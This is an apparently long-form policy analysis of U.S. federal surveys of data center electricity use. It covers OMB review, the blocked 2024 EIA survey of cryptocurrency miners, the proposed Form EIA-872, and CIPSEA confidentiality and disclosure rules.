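The review can make a survey better because EIA has little experience with data centers, while operators know which figures they can get from their meters and which they would have to guess. A question about power usage effectiveness will produce useless averages if half the respondents measure it differently. OMB also checks whether a survey's design will produce reliable statistics, which matters if many companies are likely to leave questions blank.

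The review also gives opponents two opportunities to object and lets the White House stop the survey. OMB can block a form that it finds unnecessary "for any reason", and EIA can ask it to reconsider only if EIA has significant new information. EIA's independence from the rest of the Department of Energy doesn't protect the survey from OMB, whose director serves the president. A company with influence in the White House could therefore get the survey blocked without persuading EIA.

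OMB must release its written communications with companies about a proposed form, with narrow exceptions, but this requirement does not cover phone calls. The act also prevents OMB from delaying a survey indefinitely. If OMB has not decided after 60 days, the agency can claim a control number that lasts one year. However, an agency that depends on OMB for its budget and its other surveys may prefer to wait.

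According to eCFR's *§ 1320.10 Clearance of collections of information*, OMB can suspend a survey for good cause even after approving it, unless an agency rule specifically requires the survey. EIA could better protect its data center survey by writing it into a regulation. OMB would then have 60 days to comment on the proposed rule, and if it missed that deadline, it could not reject the reporting requirement later. If OMB did comment, it could generally reject the requirement only if EIA's response was unreasonable or EIA had substantially changed the requirement without proper notice. Writing a regulation would probably take longer, and the White House could object to the rule itself.

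The two recent cases offer little evidence that industry comments alone can stop an EIA survey, since neither form had changed by its second notice. White House opposition is a greater risk to the data center survey. A specific mandate from Congress would be the best protection, particularly if it set the size threshold and reporting frequency, because OMB could otherwise approve only a version that left out most sites.

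## Why did the 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners fail?

In January 2024, EIA used emergency clearance to skip public comment on a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. OMB approved the survey two days after EIA asked, but a federal judge, who doubted that there was an emergency, blocked it four weeks later. The case ended before any court ruled on whether EIA can make large electricity users report.

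### What EIA knew about mining

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles by trial and error, a method called proof of work. A miner with a higher hash rate (the number of guesses per second) wins new coins more often but uses more electricity. Many miners moved to the United States after China cracked down on the industry in 2021.

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that mining probably used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. The estimate was based on a Cambridge research center's figure of 67 to 240 TWh for Bitcoin mining worldwide in 2023. EIA assumed that 38 percent of this mining took place in the United States, using a share that was two years old. That gave 25 to 91 TWh, out of national consumption of 3,900 TWh.

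EIA also found 137 individual mines through company reports, news articles and miners' letters to Congress. It could estimate the maximum demand of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. Running at 80 percent of that level, those 101 mines would use about 70 TWh a year, near the top of the range. But EIA based the 80 percent figure on information from a few facilities.

EIA made the mining survey compulsory. The *Supporting Statement* that accompanied its request to OMB says the agency had already used its voluntary survey of commercial buildings to study data centers and found the approach ineffective.

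### The case for an emergency

EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, explained the haste in a letter to OMB on January 24 (EIA, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities*, 2024). Bitcoin's price had risen by roughly half in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap had raised electricity demand across much of the central United States. DeCarolis warned that the combination could cause demand peaks that affected consumer prices, as mining had done in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. He also conceded that EIA could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm".

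The survey's timetable did not fit this argument. The first answers were due on February 23, and EIA planned to publish its findings in the second half of the year, too late to help manage a January cold snap. EIA cited its earlier emergency fuel surveys as precedents, including those during the 1991 war in Iraq and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but officials used the figures from those surveys to follow a crisis as it unfolded.

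The Sierra Club, an environmental group that filed a brief in the case, offered a better reason: the data would help prevent outages and price spikes the following winter. But ordinary clearance takes several months, so EIA could probably have completed it before then.

### What Form EIA-862 asked

EIA sent the 26-page Form EIA-862 to 82 companies it had identified as proof-of-work miners. Each company had to report every month on all its mining sites. EIA asked for each site's electricity consumption, the share that went to mining, and the companies that supplied the power. It also asked for the number, age, electrical load and hash rate of the mining machines. A regulator could ask much the same questions about a compute cluster, with AI chips in place of mining machines.

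The form offered companies little confidentiality. EIA promised to protect only the names of contacts and any attached electricity bills, and it reserved the right to publish everything else under the company's name. It planned to publish mostly totals, but said it might release the consumption and location of individual sites in areas where mining was highly concentrated. Other federal agencies could have obtained the facility-level answers and used them for regulation or law enforcement.

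The first version of the form warned of criminal fines and civil penalties but left out EIA's standard paragraph explaining them. In *Non-substantive change request*, EIA official Pick (2024) asked OMB on February 8 to add that paragraph. The added paragraph warned of civil penalties of up to $12,937 a day for each violation and of court orders to report. In a Federal Register notice the next day, EIA (2024) proposed continuing the survey for three years. Miners began receiving the form at about the same time, two weeks before the first deadline.

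### The miners' arguments

The day before that deadline, the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin mining company, sued the Department of Energy, EIA and OMB in the Western District of Texas. Most of their *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) concerns the claim of an emergency. The plaintiffs pointed out that Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm had told senators in April 2023 that she hoped to begin a compulsory survey sometime in 2024, which suggested little urgency. They argued that EIA was instead responding to political pressure from several senators, who had demanded the data, and from the White House, which had raised the possibility of limiting energy-intensive mining.

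They also disputed the danger from cold weather. The Texas grid operator had found that large flexible customers, largely miners, cut their consumption during a 2022 winter storm when prices and demand peaked. This finding weakened EIA's argument, although it covered only one storm in one state.

EIA had estimated that each monthly report would take half an hour. Riot said its employees had already spent more than 40 hours on the first one. At 40 hours each, all 82 companies together would have spent 3,280 hours on the first round, instead of the 41 that EIA's estimate implied. Later reports would presumably have been quicker, since a company has to compile its list of machines only once.

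The plaintiffs' other main objection was that the form asked for trade secrets. A competitor that knew a site's electricity use, hash rate, and the number and age of its machines could work out how the company ran its business. The plaintiffs claimed that such questions went beyond the information on energy consumption that EIA may demand under section 13(b) of the Federal Energy Administration Act. They made no other claim about the limits of EIA's statutory power, and did not argue that miners were too small to count as "major" energy consumers. Riot would have struggled to argue this, since its mine is in Rockdale, Texas, where EIA had identified two mining sites that could each need up to 500 MW.

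The complaint also listed procedural errors. EIA had not consulted the miners before seeking approval, and OMB had approved the survey until July 31, nine days past the statutory limit.

### What the judge found

The judge held a hearing on February 23, one day after the plaintiffs sued. Responses were due that morning, but EIA had promised not to penalize anyone for failing to respond before March 25 and not to share any answers it received. The government's lawyers argued that this promise removed the threat of prosecution and that a form that took half an hour to complete cost companies almost nothing.

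The judge nevertheless granted a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation for a few days until the court can hear fuller arguments. The plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) said that EIA's facts "fall far short" of justifying an emergency request. After reading the form, the judge also called the 30-minute estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The burden mattered because federal courts in Texas usually treat the cost of complying with a probably unlawful demand as irreparable harm if the company can't recover it. EIA's promise was not enough, since it did not bind the other defendants and implied that EIA would enforce the survey later. The order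 barred the agencies for 14 days from requiring the plaintiffs and the council's members to respond and from collecting the survey's data.

The judge did not discuss section 13 or what makes an energy consumer "major". The judge did find that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on their claims in general, citing a block of paragraphs in the complaint that includes the section 13(b) claim. But the only reason given was the weak case for an emergency, which the judge considered sufficient by itself. A data center operator could quote this general finding against EIA, but a temporary order from a trial court does not bind other judges.

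The judge mentioned the alleged risk to trade secrets without deciding whether it was real, and did not address the nine extra days or the lack of consultation. Even the finding about the emergency was only a prediction of how the case would end, made before the government had filed full written arguments.

### Settlement and a second attempt

EIA withdrew the survey on February 26, before the next hearing. In the letter attached to *Supplemental Declaration by Joseph DeCarolis*, DeCarolis (2024) told OMB that EIA could not collect any data before the end of winter because of the lawsuit. A short delay therefore defeated the purpose of the emergency survey, regardless of how the court might rule.

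The two sides settled on March 1. The *Notice of Agreement* (Texas Blockchain Council and Department of Energy, 2024) required EIA to destroy every answer it had received or might still receive, replace its February notice with a new proposal, and take comments for 60 days. The government paid $2,199.45 in costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The miners gave up their challenge to the emergency survey but kept the right to challenge any later one. Both sides asked the court to put the case on hold and close it administratively, so it produced no final judgment.

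EIA only partly kept its promise about the notice. *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension; Withdrawal* (Adeshiyan, 2024) withdrew the February proposal on March 14 without proposing a replacement. EIA held an online listening session in July. According to The Block's *Dept. of Energy begins process of drafting a new bitcoin miner survey* (2024), EIA adviser Steve Harvey asked the 115 attendees what data the agency should collect and whether existing information could replace a survey. Utility Dive reported that EIA planned to publish a proposal that quarter.

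The industry was more receptive than it had been in February, but still suspicious. Tom Mapes of the Digital Energy Council, an industry group, welcomed the more open process but said some miners feared the data might be "weaponized". Margot Paez, a Bitcoin researcher at Georgia Tech, wanted a university to run the survey instead of EIA. Lee Bratcher, the president of the Texas Blockchain Council, thought miners would be willing to share information but objected to EIA singling them out. He suggested surveying all data centers and distinguishing those that can cut their power use quickly. A mining executive quoted in Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage* also expected miners to be skeptical if EIA left out traditional data centers.

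EIA does not appear to have published the new mining proposal. The settlement set no deadline for it. The miners could have asked the court to enforce the agreement, but they had little reason to seek a survey of their own operations. In November 2026, EIA proposed a survey of data centers in general, which is close to what Bratcher had suggested.

### What carries over to data centers

EIA has used the ordinary clearance process for its data center survey, after voluntary pilots. The settlement does not require this, because EIA promised to use ordinary clearance only for a cryptocurrency mining survey. EIA could still request emergency clearance for data centers, but it would need evidence of a specific danger and a plan to use the answers in time to reduce it. For example, if several large data centers had just disconnected together and nearly caused a blackout, grid operators might need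 figures within weeks. That would be a much stronger case for emergency clearance than a rise in the price of Bitcoin.

If EIA completes the ordinary process, opponents will no longer be able to use the argument behind the restraining order. A company that still wanted to avoid a compulsory survey would probably have to argue about section 13 itself, including whether the company is a major consumer. It could sue before paying any fine, as Riot did, and might again show irreparable harm from the cost of filling in the form, but it would have a harder time showing that it was likely to win.

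EIA's burden estimate of 8.7 hours for the data center survey is more plausible than half an hour, but it may still be too low for some companies, given Riot's 40 hours. Operators can submit their own timings during the comment period, and EIA would be wise to publish how long its pilot respondents took.

EIA also needs to send the form to the right company. It addressed the mining survey to Riot, but Riot's subsidiary Whinstone, which owned and operated the Rockdale site, did not receive a form. The plaintiffs mentioned this but did not make it a separate claim. The same could easily happen at data centers where the landlord and the operator are different companies.

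The biggest change is in confidentiality. According to Voltgrid News, EIA intends to publish the data center results only as aggregates, under a 2018 law that allows confidential survey answers to be used only for statistical purposes. This makes it much harder for operators to argue that the survey would expose their trade secrets to competitors. But regulators would not get the figures for named sites that Form EIA-862 would have given them.

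## What would EIA's proposed data center survey collect?

Form EIA-872, the survey EIA proposed in November 2026, would collect a year's energy data from every American data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity. According to Voltgrid News, EIA's notice does not list the questions or say whether companies must answer them. The pilot surveys EIA ran earlier that year give a fair idea of the questions, and a letter from its administrator suggests that answers will be mandatory.

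### The 2026 pilots

On March 25, 2026, EIA announced three voluntary pilot surveys, one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in these regions. It chose web questionnaires for Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews for Northern Virginia and DC. EIA asked each company about at least one site in the region, so a company with twenty sites could report on just one, and the answers will not add up to a regional total.

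In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed survey subjects including annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, data center type, year of construction, floor area, power usage effectiveness (PUE), servers and cooling. Laila Kearney of Reuters reported in March that the first questions also covered backup power and its fuels.

EIA planned to save companies time by giving each site only some of the questions, depending on its location. That may have encouraged more companies to respond, but it also means EIA may never have timed anyone filling in a complete form, which makes its estimate of 8.7 hours for Form EIA-872 harder to trust.

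EIA wanted the first answers by May and planned to finish a second round by September 30. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November, and EIA does not appear to have released a response rate, which would help show whether a voluntary national survey could work. EIA can use the pilot data in research papers, but not as official statistics.

In an earlier pilot, part of its 2018 Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), EIA studied 50 data center buildings to find out whether it could publish separate figures for them. *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that EIA could not do so without a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation. A compulsory survey would address the lack of cooperation, but EIA would still need the list.

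### What two senators asked for

On the day EIA announced the 2026 pilots, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the agency for a compulsory annual survey of data centers and other large electricity users. In their letter, which Warren's office (2026) published, they requested data on annual, hourly and peak use, the prices that sites pay, their upfront payments and deposits, and the cost of any grid upgrades the sites cause. They also wanted to compare the consumption of AI servers with that of ordinary cloud computing.

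The senators wanted to check whether seven technology companies were keeping a White House pledge they had signed earlier that month. The companies had promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centers need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. Data on consumption and on-site generation would help to check the promise about power. To find out who paid for an upgrade such as a new substation, EIA would also need to ask about contracts and utility charges. Outsiders could hold a particular company to the pledge only if they could see its figures, and the senators recommended that EIA make the data public.

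EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on April 9 that after evaluating the pilots, "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)". Abbey gave dates for the pilots but not for the mandatory survey, and made no commitment on hourly data, prices or figures for named sites. Senator Warren's office then issued a press release titled *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The title was too strong, since a plan to develop a survey does not oblige anyone to report. In the release, Warren urged EIA to collect and share the data as soon as possible.

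### What the proposal covers

According to 商傳媒, EIA defines a data center as a separate building, or a clearly marked-off part of one, that houses servers, storage and networking equipment, and the power and cooling systems that support them. A server hall inside an office tower would count if it were big enough.

The 1 MW threshold refers to the computing equipment that a site is designed to hold. It excludes cooling and other overhead, so a site at the threshold with a PUE of 1.25 would draw 1.25 MW at full load. An inefficient site with 0.9 MW of computers could draw 1.4 MW and still be exempt.

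The definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. EIA presumably adds up the buildings' capacities. If so, an operator with four 0.6 MW buildings on such a campus would have to report them as a 2.4 MW site, although none would reach the threshold alone.

The same rule makes the data less detailed for large campuses. The hypothetical 100 MW campus would probably file one form covering both the AI developer and the bank. A campus where each building has its own substation and cooling plant might count as several sites. EIA will need to define "sharing" precisely, or companies can choose the reading that suits them.

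The 1,400 respondents that EIA expects each year are probably sites, because a company with forty data centers could hardly report on all of them in 8.7 hours. If so, dividing Smith and colleagues' national estimate of data center electricity use in 2024 by 1,400 gives an average of 137,000 MWh a year per site, equivalent to a constant load of nearly 16 MW. This average is slightly too high because the national estimate includes data centers below the threshold.

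The time estimate also suggests that the survey would ask for much more than the total from a year's electricity bills. It is ten times the 50 minutes that EIA told respondents to expect for a questionnaire in its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. EIA's notice describes the subject as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which is broad enough to include everything in the pilots.

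### Would companies have to answer?

Abbey's letter is the best evidence that they would. EIA also has a practical reason to require responses, since it told OMB in 2024 that a voluntary survey of data centers had been ineffective.

The main evidence that the survey would be voluntary is that EIA presents Form EIA-872 as part of its commercial energy statistics, and building owners have always been free to decline the commercial survey. But EIA's *2018 CBECS Supporting Statement A* shows that even this program had a compulsory part, a follow-up survey of the buildings' energy suppliers. EIA can therefore combine voluntary and compulsory forms in one program. It could even let data center operators decline and compel only their energy suppliers to respond, although it would then learn little about servers or cooling.

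The survey seems much more likely to be mandatory than voluntary, but EIA has not committed to either. EIA's online list of survey forms gives the reporting requirement and legal basis for forms in use, so an entry for Form EIA-872 should show which it is.

### What an annual figure can show

The survey would give the government its first national total for data centers' electricity use based on the companies' own records. Analysts could also use the results to test Smith and colleagues' modeled total and the assumptions behind it.

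At the hypothetical campus, for example, the operator would report 876,000 MWh and a PUE of 1.25, which imply that the computers draw 80 MW on average. If the campus had 16,000 servers, each would draw an average of 5 kW. Similar figures from hundreds of sites would show whether the Berkeley researchers' estimate of a typical server's power draw is roughly correct.

An annual total doesn't show when a site used the electricity. A campus that draws a steady 100 MW uses about 876,000 MWh a year. One that draws 150 MW for half of each day and 50 MW for the other half uses the same amount but needs a much larger grid connection. A campus that opened in July and immediately drew 200 MW would also report about that total for its first calendar year. An analyst who assumed it had run all year would underestimate its load by half. This mistake would be most common for the newest and fastest-growing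 sites.

EIA could avoid much of this confusion by asking for the site's highest demand during the year and the number of months it operated. EIA's notice mentions statistics on "electricity demand", so it may already intend to ask about peak demand.

The figures would also arrive late. The 2027 survey would cover 2026, so a campus that opened in January 2027 would first report its consumption in 2028. Grid planners would still have to rely on utilities' forecasts for campuses under construction.

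### Operators, tenants and double counting

EIA sent its pilot surveys to companies that operate data centers, and it will probably do the same with Form EIA-872. That works well for a company that owns the building and all the computers in it. At a shared site, the operator may know little about the tenants' servers, and would have to ask the tenants, guess, or leave questions about the servers blank.

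For strip malls in its 2018 survey, EIA asked a building manager or leasing agent about the whole mall, then contacted a sample of about two tenants for details of their own businesses. It could similarly ask a data center's operator about the site and send a shorter form to the largest tenants.

However, EIA could count the same electricity twice if it doesn't carefully match separate forms. Its definition of a data center includes part of a building, so the AI developer's space at the hypothetical campus might qualify as a separate data center. If the operator reported an average of 100 MW and the tenants reported their 60 and 20 MW, EIA could count 180 MW.

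### Finding the sites

EIA needs a list of data centers to survey, but Voltgrid News doesn't report how the agency will compile it. The list was one of the two weaknesses EIA identified after its 2018 pilot. Commercial databases and satellite images will reveal most large campuses, but a 1 MW server hall in an office building is much harder to find.

Omitting small sites would have little effect on the national total. If EIA missed a hundred sites that each used 1 MW all year, it would leave out about 0.9 TWh, less than half a percent of the Berkeley estimate for 2024. Missing one 500 MW site that ran at full load all year would leave out 4.4 TWh, about five times as much.

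Refusals by large companies would harm the survey more than gaps in the list. The 403 hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study account for roughly two-fifths of the Berkeley total, though the two estimates cover slightly different periods. If the survey were voluntary and the owners of those sites declined, EIA would have to go back to estimating much of the industry's consumption.

Small omissions matter more to a regulator interested in a particular neighborhood or power line. EIA could find more of the missing sites by asking operators to list every data center they run and asking large tenants where they rent space. It could also ask utilities to list customers that use more than 1 MW, then work out which are data centers.

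### Changes that others want

Like the senators, two outside groups want more detail. In its June paper, ARI calls for Congress to order a mandatory survey that separates the electricity used for computing, cooling and power delivery, and distinguishes training from inference. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants EIA to track water use and emissions as well, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026).

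| Information | Did EIA list it among the pilots' subjects? | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity use | Yes | Warren and Hawley, ARI |
| Cooling | Yes, but not necessarily its electricity use | ARI |
| Hourly and peak electricity use | No | Warren and Hawley |
| Prices and upfront payments | No | Warren and Hawley |
| AI compared with other computing | No | Warren and Hawley |
| Training compared with inference | No | ARI |
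| Water use and emissions | No | Federation of American Scientists |

Operators could supply the hourly readings and prices fairly easily, because they have meters and bills. The split between training and inference would be much harder to get, because a developer may use the same chips for training one week and inference the next. EIA would have to define the categories and rely on the developers' own logs.

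ARI also hopes that better data will narrow the estimates of the electricity used to produce a single chatbot answer, which range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Annual figures for each site would help only if developers also disclosed how many questions their models answered there, and EIA did not list that number among the subjects of the pilots.

The cryptocurrency miners' lawsuit is probably the best guide to what operators will say about the proposal. Riot objected to giving EIA a site's electricity use together with the number and age of its machines, and operators could object to the pilots' questions about servers on the same grounds. EIA's plan to publish only aggregates should reassure some companies, but others may still offer to report their electricity use if EIA drops the questions about servers. If EIA agreed, it would get a reliable national total but would not learn how heavily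 the servers are used, which is a major source of uncertainty in the Berkeley forecast.

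## Can survey answers be used for enforcement?

EIA plans to collect its data center survey under a confidentiality pledge. Other agencies could not then use a site's answers to regulate or prosecute its operator unless the operator consented or had lied to EIA. EIA's surveys of utilities and power plants carry no such pledge, and EIA must give those answers to any federal agency that requests them for official use. EIA could choose either arrangement for data centers, but it must do so before collecting the answers.

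### What the pledge covers

The pledge is based on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and replaced with an expanded version in the 2018 law that EIA's notice cites. The U.S. Code (2022) defines a statistical purpose as describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members. Any other use of identifiable data is nonstatistical, including regulatory, law enforcement or court uses that affect a particular respondent, and the release of an answer under a public records request.

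EIA staff may use answers collected under a confidentiality pledge only for statistics. EIA can't disclose them in identifiable form for any other use without the respondent's informed consent. A figure is identifiable if someone could reasonably infer whose it is, even indirectly. Removing the name of a 500 MW campus from a table would not be enough if the state had only one campus of that size. An official who willfully discloses a pledged answer, knowing that the law forbids it, commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

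The same penalty applies to EIA's "agents", outsiders who do statistical work under its control and agree in writing to follow the same rules. According to EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019), 574 people completed the agency's confidentiality training in 2018, and 446 of them were contractors serving as agents. The 11 surveys for which EIA used the pledge that year included its survey of commercial buildings but no electric power surveys.

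CIPSEA lets EIA give law enforcement an answer it pledged to keep confidential if the answer itself was false. Suppose the hypothetical campus averages 100 MW, and its operator reports that figure to EIA but tells an agency overseeing AI that the site averages 60 MW. The exception doesn't apply because EIA received the truth, so an EIA employee who noticed the contradiction could not report it. Reporting 60 MW to EIA as well would be riskier for the operator, because EIA could then refer the case to prosecutors, although it would first need other evidence, such as utility bills, to discover the lie.

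The act also preserves Congress's power to obtain data for a statistical purpose, such as overseeing EIA's statistical work. Senator Warren instead wants to use the data to hold individual companies to their White House promises about power. Data collected under a confidentiality pledge could show how the industry as a whole was behaving, but Congress could not count on getting one company's answers to show that the company had broken its promise.

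### The Justice Department's 1991 opinion

Energy companies worried about enforcement long before data centers became an issue. Eight of them went to federal court to challenge an EIA order requiring 27 companies to report on their finances and operations (Stapleton, 1979, *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, 1981). Justice Powell dissented, noting that the report contained 7,200 separate requests for information. The Department of Energy released the answers on request to other agencies, including the offices that enforce antitrust law.

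A second dispute began in 1990, when the Justice Department's Antitrust Division investigated a jump in heating oil prices after a cold December, and later a rise in gasoline prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The National Research Council's *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993) gives the fullest account. The division asked EIA for prices, production and other data, some of it for named companies. EIA offered totals but refused to release individual companies' records. With a few exceptions, its 1980 disclosure policy let other departments have such records only for statistical purposes, and EIA had told survey respondents about the policy.

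The Justice Department referred the disagreement to its Office of Legal Counsel, which ruled on March 20, 1991 that the Federal Energy Administration Act required EIA to produce the records. According to EIA's later summary of the opinion, EIA must provide company data to any federal agency that requests it for official use, which may include enforcing federal law. The office does not appear to have published the opinion, so its full reasoning is hard to check. The legal archive Hall Approved lists 13 of the office's opinions from 1991, but not this one.

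The Antitrust Division never received the company records. After months of further negotiation, it closed both investigations, having received only some aggregate data from EIA. The Justice Department still maintained that it was entitled to the records and would seek such records in future cases if necessary.

The ruling showed that EIA could not keep its promise of confidentiality. In August 1991, EIA wrote to about 25,000 respondents that its policy had changed. The National Research Council panel concluded that companies familiar with the old policy had been misled, and it recommended confidentiality legislation for every federal statistical agency that lacked it. EIA had already tried more than once to get such a law. The panel also found that other statistical agencies would not share their lists of companies with EIA because it could not guarantee confidentiality, so EIA had to build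 its own lists at considerable cost.

CIPSEA fixed the main problem by barring EIA from disclosing data collected under a confidentiality pledge for nonstatistical purposes under named provisions of three energy statutes, including the one the Justice Department had relied on. But only the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics may share identifiable business data under the act's special arrangement, so EIA may still have to compile its own list of data centers.

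The 1991 opinion still governs data that EIA collects without the pledge. EIA tells utilities in its current Form 861 instructions that it must provide their data to other federal agencies for official use. Other parts of the Department of Energy and any committee of Congress can also request the data.

### The same figure with and without the pledge

Suppose the hypothetical campus reports its annual use of 876,000 MWh on Form EIA-872, under the pledge, and again on an imaginary EIA form that has no pledge. The table shows who could obtain the figure from EIA in each case without the operator's consent.

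| Who wants the figure, and why | With the pledge | Without the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| EIA, to calculate a national total | Yes | Yes |
| An approved researcher, to study data centers as a group | Yes, under EIA's controls | Yes, if EIA shares or publishes it |
| FERC, to check what the operator told its grid operator | No | Yes |
| The Justice Department, for an antitrust case | No | Yes |
| A federal agency, to check an AI developer's declaration | No | Yes |
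| A congressional committee, to hold the company to a promise | Probably not | Yes |
| A state utility commission, to set the site's rates | No | Only if EIA shares or publishes it |
| The Justice Department, to prosecute a false answer to EIA | Yes | Yes |

FERC can normally request information that the Department of Energy holds, but CIPSEA overrides that right for data collected under its confidentiality pledge. State commissions gain less than federal agencies do from a survey without that pledge, because the 1991 opinion covers only federal requests.

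Some of the campus's electricity probably already appears in Form EIA-923, a survey with no confidentiality pledge. The form collects generation and fuel use from power plants, according to an EIA notice. If the campus's gas turbines report there as a power plant, a federal agency could learn that they produced 262,800 MWh. It would still need the utility's figure of 613,200 MWh to calculate the site's total.

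### Does confidentiality produce better answers?

Statisticians have argued since the 19th century that companies answer more fully and truthfully if regulators can't see their forms. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which asked the Census Bureau in the late 1950s for individual companies' reports to use in antitrust investigations. Edwin Goldfield, a Census Bureau official, refused and suggested that the FTC put its own name on a blank census form and send it to the companies. In a 1991 interview quoted in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005), Goldfield said FTC staff replied that companies would answer less honestly if the questions came from an enforcement agency.

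The FTC then began demanding the copies companies had kept of their census forms. In June 1961, Census Bureau director Richard Scammon wrote to the Justice Department that the bureau was missing reports from some of its largest respondents and that companies were becoming more reluctant to supply data voluntarily. Scammon was defending the bureau's interests and gave no numbers, but losing even a few of the largest respondents would seriously harm a survey of data centers.

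EIA's experience after 1991 suggests otherwise. By January 1992, its letter to 25,000 respondents had prompted only about 50 letters and 200 telephone calls. By the end of that year, EIA had seen no effect on how completely or promptly companies answered. This is weak evidence about what would happen after an actual disclosure, since the Justice Department had not obtained any company's records. It also doesn't show whether companies had started deliberately distorting their answers.

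EIA has not always considered a confidentiality pledge necessary for a high response rate. It expected more than 90 percent of the cryptocurrency mining industry, measured by capacity, to answer its 2024 survey, even though the survey offered little confidentiality. EIA based this on response rates of over 95 percent in comparable surveys of businesses. A legal duty to answer probably raises response rates more than a pledge does.

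Opponents of statistical secrecy object that it makes the government ignore evidence it already has. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, told Congress in 1962 that the administration of justice should not become a game of "blind man's buff" between departments. The objection is especially strong for data centers because EIA's survey could be the only nationwide source of measured data on individual sites. Without access to the survey, an agency investigating one campus would have to collect the same data again, and it might not know which campuses to investigate.

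A confidentiality pledge would probably improve operators' answers about servers more than their answers about purchased electricity. An operator can't easily understate the electricity it buys, because the utility has its own meter readings and bills. EIA has no comparable check on the number and age of the servers in a data center, which are also the details companies most want to hide from competitors.

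### Ways to get the figure to a regulator

EIA could split the form, asking for annual electricity use without the confidentiality pledge and keeping the questions about servers under it. CIPSEA allows a statistical agency to collect data for nonstatistical purposes if it clearly separates those data and warns the public before collection. EIA already treats parts of Form 861 differently. It withholds some figures reported by power marketers, which sell electricity without necessarily owning plants or lines, until nine months after the reporting year, but makes most of the form public immediately.

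EIA would need to make this change before sending out the survey, because it can't withdraw the pledge from answers it has already collected. Operators that accepted a survey published only in aggregate might also oppose one that let federal regulators see each site's consumption.

EIA could disclose a company's answer to a particular agency without changing the survey if the company gave informed consent and the head of EIA approved. At a shared campus, EIA might need consent from both the operator and the AI developer to release data on the developer's share of the electricity. This is because CIPSEA counts both the organization that supplies information and the organization it describes as respondents.

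Consent is most useful to companies that want to prove a claim. For example, the technology companies that promised the White House they would supply their own power could authorize EIA to confirm their figures. A company that had broken its promise would presumably refuse. A regulator could make consent a condition of a permit or contract, but the company might argue that consent given under such pressure was not genuine.

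Another agency can also ask the operator for the same figure under its own legal powers. CIPSEA restricts what EIA does with the answer it receives but does not make the campus's electricity use secret. If the other agency needed OMB's approval, it could justify duplicating EIA's survey by pointing out that the law prevents it from using EIA's answers. A bill in Congress to add computing sites to Form 861 may also create a parallel source if it becomes law, since EIA now collects that form without the CIPSEA confidentiality pledge.

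A regulator with subpoena power might even be able to demand the operator's own copy of Form EIA-872. In December 1961, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the St. Regis Paper Company had to give the FTC its copies of census forms, reasoning that the census law restricted only the officials who received the reports. Congress responded the next year by reaffirming the confidentiality of census reports. Courts now can't admit those reports as evidence without the respondent's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. CIPSEA has no similar provision, and its restrictions apply to agencies and their staff, so the reasoning in the St. Regis case could apply to the operator's copy. Usually, though, a regulator would do better to demand the underlying meter readings, which are more detailed and harder to dispute.

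### What published totals can hide

Regulators could also use EIA's published totals, but those will be least informative in places with few data centers. If a county has one site, the county total is that site's answer. If it has two, each operator can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. If one company owns all the sites in a county, the total reveals that company's consumption there.

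Even three separate companies may not be enough. Suppose a county contains the hypothetical 100 MW campus, a 50 MW site and a 1 MW site, all running at those levels throughout the year. Their combined use is

876,000 + 438,000 + 8,760 = 1,322,760 MWh

The operator of the 50 MW site can subtract its own 438,000 MWh and get 884,760 MWh, only 1 percent above the campus's true figure.

Statistical agencies often guard against this with the *p*-percent rule. They withhold a total if the second-largest respondent could use it to estimate the largest respondent's figure to within *p* percent. If *T* is the total, *x*₁ the largest figure and *x*₂ the second largest, they withhold the total when

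*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

If *p* is 10, the smaller sites in the county must together use at least 87,600 MWh before the agency can publish the total. The 1 MW site uses a tenth of that, so the county would need ten such sites.

The agency usually has to hide a second county too, because otherwise anyone could subtract the published counties from the state total to recover the missing figure. The same problem can affect an entire state if it has few sites or one company dominates. It also limits tables by size or type of data center, because the largest AI campuses may be the only sites in their category.

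EIA does not appear to have announced which rule it will use for data centers. In general, it tries to minimize the chance that readers can infer a respondent's answer from published statistics, according to its *Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information Based on Survey Data*. EIA could publish more by combining neighboring counties or states, but a grid planner studying one substation would learn little from a regional total.

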